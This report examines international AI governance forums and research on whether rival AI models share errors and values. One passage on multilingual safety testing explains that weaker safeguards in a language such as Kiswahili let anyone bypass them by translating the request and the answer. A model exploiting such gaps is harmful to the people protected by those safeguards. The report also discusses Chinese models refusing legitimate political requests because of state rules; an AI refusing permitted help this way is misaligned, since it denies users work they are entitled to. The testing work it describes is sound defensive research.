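Some governments avoid choosing a side. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, alongside the United States and Britain, and signed the WAICO agreement in 2026. A country that cannot build its own frontier model has good reason to accept training and test results from anyone who offers them.

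### What a seat allows a country to do

The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows no more than two of them to share a nationality or an employer, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United States and China can therefore each hold at most 5% of the seats. The panel assesses existing research in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to demand a developer's unpublished test results, so its experts may know less about a new model than the developer's staff.

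The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will also try to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Those priorities could shape later negotiations, but they won't bind anyone. The General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

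In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. Several frontier developers separately promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The summit was also a chance for the American delegation to sell American AI. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

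WAICO is the only one of the new forums with its own treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that its members will exchange policies and standards, train people, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and encourage open-source development, all for civilian purposes. Two-thirds of the members must attend a decision-making session. They first seek consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if only 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 can carry a decision.

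China gets one vote and no veto, a much smaller formal share than the United States would have in Forethought's international AGI project. China will have more influence in practice, because it hosts the headquarters and has most of the technology that other members want. The treaty also allows companies and individuals to donate if the members approve, so a Chinese developer could help fund the organisation that discusses its industry's standards.

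The organisation's first decisions may involve very few countries. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, and on 9 November China announced that it was the first to ratify. With only three members, two would be enough to hold a session, and they could set rules before the other signatories joined.

The network of AI safety and security institutes began with nine countries and the European Union. Its members develop tests together and compare results. Some can examine models before release, but only through agreements with developers. A new member would gain the network's testing methods and other institutes to work with, but would have to negotiate its own access to closed models.

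Britain hopes to reach a broader agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for this "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from people who would misuse it.

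The Compact could do more for non-Western governments than the UN forums if it gave all of them incident reports and test results that now go mainly to the American and British governments. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its promises. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, so there is no binding British rule for others to copy. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

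A country can also lose its seat in an informal group. President Trump announced in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

| Forum | Information | Standards | Resources | Power to block a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Published research and whatever developers volunteer | Indirect influence through its findings | None | None |
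| UN Global Dialogue | Other governments' experience | Non-binding priorities | No fund of its own | None |
| New Delhi summit | Usage statistics, if companies keep their promises | Voluntary declaration | Only what participants offer | None |
| WAICO | Shared practices | Common standards among members | Training, and possibly technology | None |
| Network of institutes | Joint test results | Testing methods | Shared expertise | None, except through a member's own laws |
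| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Incident reports and outside checks, if agreed | Common safety principles | Help from Britain's AI Security Institute | None in the present proposal |

### Three results, and what they were worth

Governments changed the UN panel's scope during the negotiations that created it. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June 2025 draft, used the phrase "non-military domain" in its opening paragraph only to describe an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. By 17 July, a new draft described the panel and the Dialogue themselves as "limited to the non-military domain". The General Assembly adopted that wording in August. The drafts don't show who asked for the change.

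Whoever sought the change won a significant concession, because the panel cannot study the autonomous drones and military networks that would matter most in an AI-enabled coup. The change may also have been needed to reach agreement, since the Assembly adopted the final text without a vote. A forum that includes every government can therefore lack a mandate to examine the most dangerous things governments do with AI.

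Poorer countries have had some success getting their demand for computing power into UN texts, but much less in obtaining it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes training and cooperation on AI. The 2025 resolution that created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance put high-performance computing for developing countries and open AI models on the Dialogue's agenda. It is hard to tell how much of that wording came from China's campaign.

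The same resolution provided no money to buy chips. The UN must support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", while donors may pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. Chesterman recalls that governments discussing more ambitious institutions in 2024 had little interest in them and even less money for them.

Countries that gained better access to computing mostly got it outside AI governance bodies. Alongside *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran a headline about the United States relaxing chip restrictions for the UAE after the UAE supported it in a conflict with Iran. In Africa, Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's company Cassava Technologies announced a partnership with Nvidia in March 2025 to build what Stanford HAI calls the continent's first "AI factory". The UAE deal depended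 on an alliance and the Cassava deal on private money, so neither is much help to a poor government with nothing to offer in return.

The best evidence that wider participation can improve safety comes from language testing. In 2025 the network of institutes published the results of an exercise led by Singapore, with Kenya, Japan, South Korea and several Western members taking part. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The models' safeguards varied by language, and the automated grades sometimes differed from the judgments of the people who checked them.

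Differences like these also matter to people who speak only English. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 2% of harmful requests in nine languages, including English, but 20% in Kiswahili. Testing in English would show a failure rate of 2%, and the average across all ten languages would be only 3.8%. But anyone with a translation tool could ask in Kiswahili and translate the answer back, so the highest failure rate matters most for deliberate misuse.

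A Kenyan tester who finds such a weakness therefore helps people everywhere, including in the country where the model was built. But the network could only publish its results and could not make a developer fix the weakness.

### The case for wider participation

UN Secretary-General António Guterres bases the case for wider participation on legitimacy. At WAICO's launch, he said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape everyone's future, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). People who must live with a rule have a claim to be heard when others write it, even if their participation would not change the rule.

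Non-Western participation may also make AI rules easier to enforce. A rule against hosting dangerous open models would achieve little if a company could move its servers to one of a hundred countries that had never agreed to it. Governments seem more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write, but they also need trained officials and the power to inspect data centres.

Local knowledge may be the strongest reason for non-Western participation, as the language tests suggest. An engineer in San Francisco may not know which rumour could start violence in an Ethiopian town, or which remedy a village clinic would be tempted to use. But this argument requires people with that knowledge to take part in testing, and diplomats who speak at meetings in Geneva will rarely be among them.

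### Are large forums too slow and too weak?

The UN's record so far supports the critics who call large forums slow. Governments agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024. They settled the terms 11 months later, appointed the panel in February 2026 and received its first report that July. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, it grew more than tenfold over those 21 months. The panel itself worked fast, with its 40 members finishing the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

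Forums with few non-Western members can also make slow progress. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible countries had signed it and none had ratified it. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, says the negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus, including letting each country decide how far the treaty's rules apply directly to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

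Western governments haven't consistently defended safety either. The United States and Britain launched AI safety institutes after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and within two years both had dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. Chesterman notes that many who attended the Paris summit found it closer to a trade show than a meeting about managing AI. A smaller group of rich countries might agree faster, but not necessarily on stricter rules.

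*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Chatham House researchers Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), gives a less hopeful reason to keep the large forums going. It argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Diplomats who already know one another, and scientists who have already agreed on the evidence, could then save months. The June export order shows how far the forums still have to go. It came a few weeks before the first Dialogue, whose mandate gives a country that loses access to a model no way to challenge the decision.

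### Does inclusion strengthen authoritarian governments?

WAICO's members include Russia, Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. Basu fears that China will use the organisation to agree on positions with its partners and then take them to the UN, where they could weaken protection for individual rights. He also warns that models from Chinese companies may censor subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use them. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, calls the combination of Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure a "tech trap".

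This objection is serious because a government with a seat in AI governance may not represent its people. A military ruler who argues for national sovereignty over AI may want to protect the country from a foreign company, or may want freedom to surveil its citizens. If sovereignty becomes the main principle of AI governance, wider participation by governments could reduce dependence on foreign developers but also help rulers entrench themselves.

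But keeping these governments out wouldn't stop them from using AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China can already offer the Global South strong open-weight models at a much lower price than the leading American ones, and the appeal of these models doesn't depend on a seat in any forum. Basu also finds that most developing countries have not adopted China's views wholesale and see value in human-rights protections too. In May he could still write that they had not backed China's proposed institutions, but two months later 28 other governments signed the WAICO agreement. A signature is weaker support than ratification or funding.

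The American government has made China's task easier. Basu describes how it has withdrawn from international groups on digital rights and cyber training and reduced the number of cyber diplomats at the State Department. A country that wants help training its officials may accept China's offer because it has no other offers.

WAICO's members may not be able to rely on China either. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although Chinese developers said they felt no pressure to close their models. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would oblige China to keep providing new versions of its models.

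### Small groups with members from every region

One response to slow forums is to work in smaller ones. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers can gain more influence by combining complementary strengths than by each pursuing independence. Deciding whom to trust is difficult, however. When Britain announced that it would work with other middle powers on AI security, the partners it named were France, Germany and Canada, all Western countries (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

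A small group can still include members from many regions. The UN panel has only 40 members, and the language tests needed only a few institutes. A technical group could reserve places for each region, choose its members for their expertise and publish its methods, while the larger forums decided which harms it should examine first. Political disputes in those forums would delay the choice of priorities but not every test.

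Such a group would need money as well as expertise. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so most governments could afford it. Renting 38 H100 chips, twice the number needed to store Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost about $82,000 a month at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. A regional institute in Nairobi or Dhaka could test every important open model for a few million dollars a year, including salaries.

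Closed models are harder for outsiders to test, because the developer decides who may test them and how deeply. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could let their researchers work alongside people who already have access to these models. Those countries would learn more, but they would depend on Britain's permission and on its agreements with the developers.

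### When is a seat more than symbolic?

Kenya's seat in the network helped to add Kiswahili to a safety test, but it gave Kenya no power over the models' developers. Critics of symbolic inclusion object that seats without compute or votes change nothing, which is right about control but too strong about representation. Chesterman argues more broadly that a few companies make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, and that no arrangement of international institutions changes this by itself.

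Votes alone would not solve the problem. Each of WAICO's 38 members has one, but together they could not make OpenAI delay a release. The European Union can, because its AI Act has legal force and developers want to sell to its roughly 450 million people.

Some non-Western governments already use their markets this way for data. By 2024, countries in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that require companies to keep certain data within national borders, compared with three in North America, according to Stanford HAI. These rules give governments some control over information about their citizens. They don't make a model safer, and they can raise its price or discourage a company from offering it.

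The risk that a developer will leave a market rather than meet its requirements is greatest for a small country acting alone. Suppose ten countries each want a developer to test its model in their languages before selling it to them. The developer earns $1.2 million in profit from each country. The tests would cost $1.5 million for one country or $10 million for all ten. If one country makes the demand alone, the developer will lose $300,000 by complying and may leave the market. If all ten make it together, the tests will cost less than the $12 million in profit at stake, and the developer should agree.

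The ten countries would need a shared list of tests, people who can check the results, and confidence that none of them will make a separate deal. They could negotiate all three through a regional body such as the African Union. The bargain would work only while the developer wanted their business. Their citizens could also still download untested open models, so the countries would need their own institute to examine those.

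## Do different owners produce models with different values and failures?

A country with no influence over any developer can still let its citizens choose among models from several developers. This choice reduces the risk of shared failure only if the models make different mistakes, and it counters the narrowing of values only if they answer contested questions differently.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people or institutions rely on the same AI system, or on systems so similar that they make the same decisions. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If the systems are identical, they fail together 10% of the time.

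A monoculture can arise even if everyone chooses sensibly. If one model has an 8% error rate and another has a 10% error rate, every hospital will buy the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared system can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than less accurate systems that err independently.

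### How often do rivals fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. It measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

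In the study, having different owners did little to reduce shared mistakes. On the first set of questions, its regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will share a wrong answer 74% of the time. For two such models from the same company, the figure is about two percentage points higher. The best models make the most similar mistakes, and hospitals and banks are most likely to buy those models.

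These figures say which mistakes two models make when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. That depends on their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

P(both wrong) = *p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

If two models each fail 10% of the time, they fail together 1% of the time when their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation for 15 open-weight models by reading their internal activity as they judged whether claims were true. It averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, the two models would fail together 4.2% and 3.3% of the time, respectively.

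The benefit was even smaller in the actual tests. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. Under a second way of reading the models, the same-family rate was lower, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Switching to another family can mean switching to a less accurate model, which cancels out the gain from variety.

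Rival models can become more alike and still fail together less often if each becomes more reliable. By the same formula, two models that each fail 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their failures, fail together 7.2% of the time. If each improves to a 5% failure rate, they fail together only 2.6% of the time, even if the correlation rises to 0.5.

For larger groups, one can ask how many independent opinions the models are worth. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, the answer is approximately

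*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on the same measure, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the models were so alike.

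Average correlations can hide the most dangerous cases, in which everything fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes these with a simple model. With probability π, a question defeats every system. Otherwise, each system fails independently with probability *a*. The chance that all *m* systems fail is then

π + (1 − π)*aᵐ*.

Suppose each system still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures are on questions that every system fails, so π is 5% and *a* is about 5.3%. Three systems then fail together 5.0% of the time, instead of 0.1%. A fourth or a tenth developer would hardly change this, because adding systems cannot bring the risk below π.

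Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when choosing from a list, but all the models got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers. In a large group choosing from a list, at least one model will probably guess correctly. People seldom give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests probably make rival models look less likely to fail together than they are. The counts are small, and the true rate of shared failure on the mathematics problems could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

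Models also share mistakes in specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | General multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both models erred |
| Kohli | 9, from 7 companies | Relations between sentences | All wrong on 5.1% of items |
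| Chen | 67, from 21 providers | Mathematics problems | All wrong on 5.2% |
| Chen | 18 | Competitive programming | All wrong on 7.9% (5 of 63) |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Colombian law | Same wrong option 87% of the time |

### Why competing models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public web, so the models share many of the same gaps. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products. The two companies' models tended to leave out the same lesser-known brands, but picked different favourites from the brands they found. The paper attributes the omissions to shared sources and similar designs, and the different favourites partly to post-training. A new developer's model that uses the same web data might therefore recommend different brands but still miss the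 ones the others miss.

Post-training can also make models more uniform. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified it as the main reason a model's output is less varied than the text it learned from. Training on text that other models wrote reduces variety further. Developers do this deliberately in distillation, but it can also happen by accident because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots.

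Some developers build on a competitor's weights. The Emirati model K2 Think started from Alibaba's Qwen, so it shares much of Qwen's training despite having a different owner. In one of the two question sets Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a basic architecture raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did.

Many developers also depend on the same chips, so a shortage, or a flaw in the chips or their software, could disrupt several of them at once. The effect of shared chips on model behaviour is less clear. An Nvidia chip doesn't determine how a model answers a question about Colombian law, but developers may favour similar designs because those run efficiently on the available hardware.

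The models' similarity is easy to exaggerate. A widely discussed paper called them an "Artificial Hivemind" because they answered open-ended requests so similarly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this, but they found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Their criticism concerns creative writing and doesn't apply to studies that count wrong answers.

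### What separate developers protect against

Separate developers are most useful when a model becomes unavailable. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, even if those companies' models made the same mistakes. Customers could do the same if one company went bankrupt or had a technical failure. This protection weakens if the developers rent the same data centres or receive the same government order.

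Having several developers protects users from wrong answers mainly when they can check which answer is right. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A programmer can run several models' code and keep the version that works, but a patient can't test five conflicting diagnoses this way, and even five matching ones may repeat the same mistake. The choice of models also matters. When Chen combined models of similar quality whose errors were less correlated, the group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 percentage points.

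Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many people assume. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rates poorly will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so each rejected applicant makes room for another, and the runner-up at one firm may be first choice at the next once the winner has taken the first job.

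This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, but it doesn't apply to the failures that worry regulators. If every hospital's model recommends the wrong dose on the same day, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several algorithms can gather more information than one. They add that a single system could combine those algorithms and do at least as well, which suggests that variety among models matters, whoever owns them.

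Adding new owners therefore protects fairly well against outages and withdrawals, but only weakly against shared mistakes. A backup model from a different company may still fail on the same cases as the main one, so a regulator who wants to prevent shared mistakes could require hospitals and banks to test for this.

### Do foreign models answer like foreign people?

To study the narrowing of values, researchers often give models questionnaires that people have already answered. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of Chinese and American models. It tested ten of each on two questionnaires, one about moral principles such as loyalty and equality, and the other about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered each question 20 times, in English and in Chinese, and the study compared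 the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

Their measure, cosine similarity, treats each set of answers as a list of numbers, *u* for the model and *v* for the person:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ*uᵢ*² √Σ*vᵢ*²).

They first adjusted the answers so each list averaged zero. A score of 1 then means the two lists have the same pattern of high and low answers, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

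American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the second, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

The questionnaire on moral principles is weaker evidence of which population a model resembles, because it barely distinguished Chinese respondents from American ones. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The questions about justifying actions did distinguish the two groups.

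*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) examined fewer models and reached a different conclusion. It found that two American models, GPT and Llama, broadly matched American values, while two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, matched Chinese values when taken together. But DeepSeek alone matched Chinese values poorly, so the result for China depends heavily on Qwen. The study with 20 models is better evidence about developers in general, though its models are now more than a year old.

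Researchers have paid less attention to European and Gulf models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, prompted 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Two Gulf models, Jais from the UAE and Silma from Saudi Arabia, stood out as conservative and nationalist. They described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups less favourably than Western models did. Teuken, a German-led model designed to reflect European values, stood out in the opposite direction when it answered in French or Spanish.

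This is the best evidence that new owners can add variety, but the three models that stood out were all small (7 to 30 billion parameters). Some of the difference could come from limited training, and a frontier model from the same owners might differ less from its rivals. The study also included no survey of people in the UAE or Germany, so it doesn't show whose views the models represented.

None of these studies tested an Indian-made model such as Sarvam's. Researchers have instead compared foreign models' answers with those of Indian respondents. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared how individualist the advice from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini was with surveys in each country. The advice was more individualist than local opinion by 1.85 points on the study's scale in Nigeria and by 0.82 in India. In Japan, all three models erred in the other direction, giving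 more traditional, group-minded advice than modern Japanese survey answers would support. The researchers suspect that the models learned the same old stereotype. If so, a Japanese user who compared all three would find that they agreed and have no reason to doubt them.

The values a model expresses can vary with the language of the prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 models against surveys in five countries and found that most answers were secular and favoured self-expression, but some models shifted towards traditional answers in Hindi. A single developer's models can therefore express a wider range of values than their English answers suggest. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which telling GPT-4 models to answer as a person from a particular country brought them closer to that country's survey answers in 71–81%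 of cases, though a substantial gap remained.

In any comparison based on questionnaires, a model could match a country's answers and still give advice that few people there would follow. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants' answers to general questions about values only weakly predicted what they prioritised in concrete situations, such as a family dispute.

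### Local opinion or local censorship?

Chinese models differ much more clearly from American ones on Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the others refused at most 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave some false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

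Two comparisons suggest that these refusals reflect government rules more than public opinion. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious or less capable. The gap also remained large when the questions were in English, so Chinese-language training data can't be the whole explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The study can't prove that these rules caused the refusals, but the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect in August 2023 refused the fewest questions.

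In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse help with political activity in China than with the same activity in a foreign or fictional country. They also often refused to help organise peaceful gatherings in support of the government. A government that fears any independent organisation has a reason to object to such gatherings, but ordinary Chinese people have no obvious reason to. The pattern also appeared in open-weight models, so downloading the weights may not remove it.

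Russian models show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when the question was in Russian and when it concerned someone born in Russia. Google's Gemini app, which has strict safety filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals only meant that a model didn't recognise the name. Even so, a user who can choose between models from rival countries may get an answer from one that another refuses to give.

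American ownership doesn't protect models from foreign censorship either. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The Chinese text that models learn from includes state media, regardless of who trains the models.

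On this evidence, Chinese developers have widened the range of political answers more than the range of moral ones. Their models give users a source that depends less on American companies but doesn't necessarily reflect the views of Chinese people.

### Public input without new owners

A cheaper way to widen a model's values is to let the public help write its rules. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles and trains the model to judge and improve its own answers by them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. The researchers turned the results into a "public" constitution and used it to train a model.

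About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. Public input therefore needn't make a model worse, but every participant was American, so the model may not have reflected the world's values.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the further problem that the majority's principles govern everyone. Polis can reduce this by grouping people who vote alike and scoring each proposal by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 800 people form one group and 200 another. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a proposal, it has 76% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A proposal with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it.

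Anthropic kept control throughout. *C3AI* (2025) notes that the researchers rewrote the public's statements to make them usable in training. The company decided what to do with the result, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers have explored such methods but haven't meaningfully adopted them.

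OpenAI consulted a more international group for *Collective alignment* (2025). More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and after an internal review OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. It did not report a before-and-after test of a model like the one in Anthropic's experiment. In a related exercise, whose ratings OpenAI published separately, participants rated features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), which shows how strongly people care as well as what they prefer.

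High agreement may partly reflect who took part. OpenAI had earlier funded several teams to test democratic methods, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Farmers in rural Nigeria, where the gap between models' advice and local values was widest, are among the people least likely to take part in such a survey.

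Governments could use the same methods for national models. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution for a model built in the public interest, but it has no results yet. A country could try this without training a frontier model by applying its constitution to an existing open-weight model in post-training. The model would probably keep many of the original's factual errors. Its values would depend on who approved the final text, and a government that could remove any principle it disliked could use the procedure to claim a public mandate for its censorship.

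Who sets the rules for post-training therefore seems to affect the narrowing of values more than the number of owners does. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the participants in their experiments representation by asking for their views and acting on some of them. The participants would have shared control only if the companies had agreed in advance to be bound by the result.
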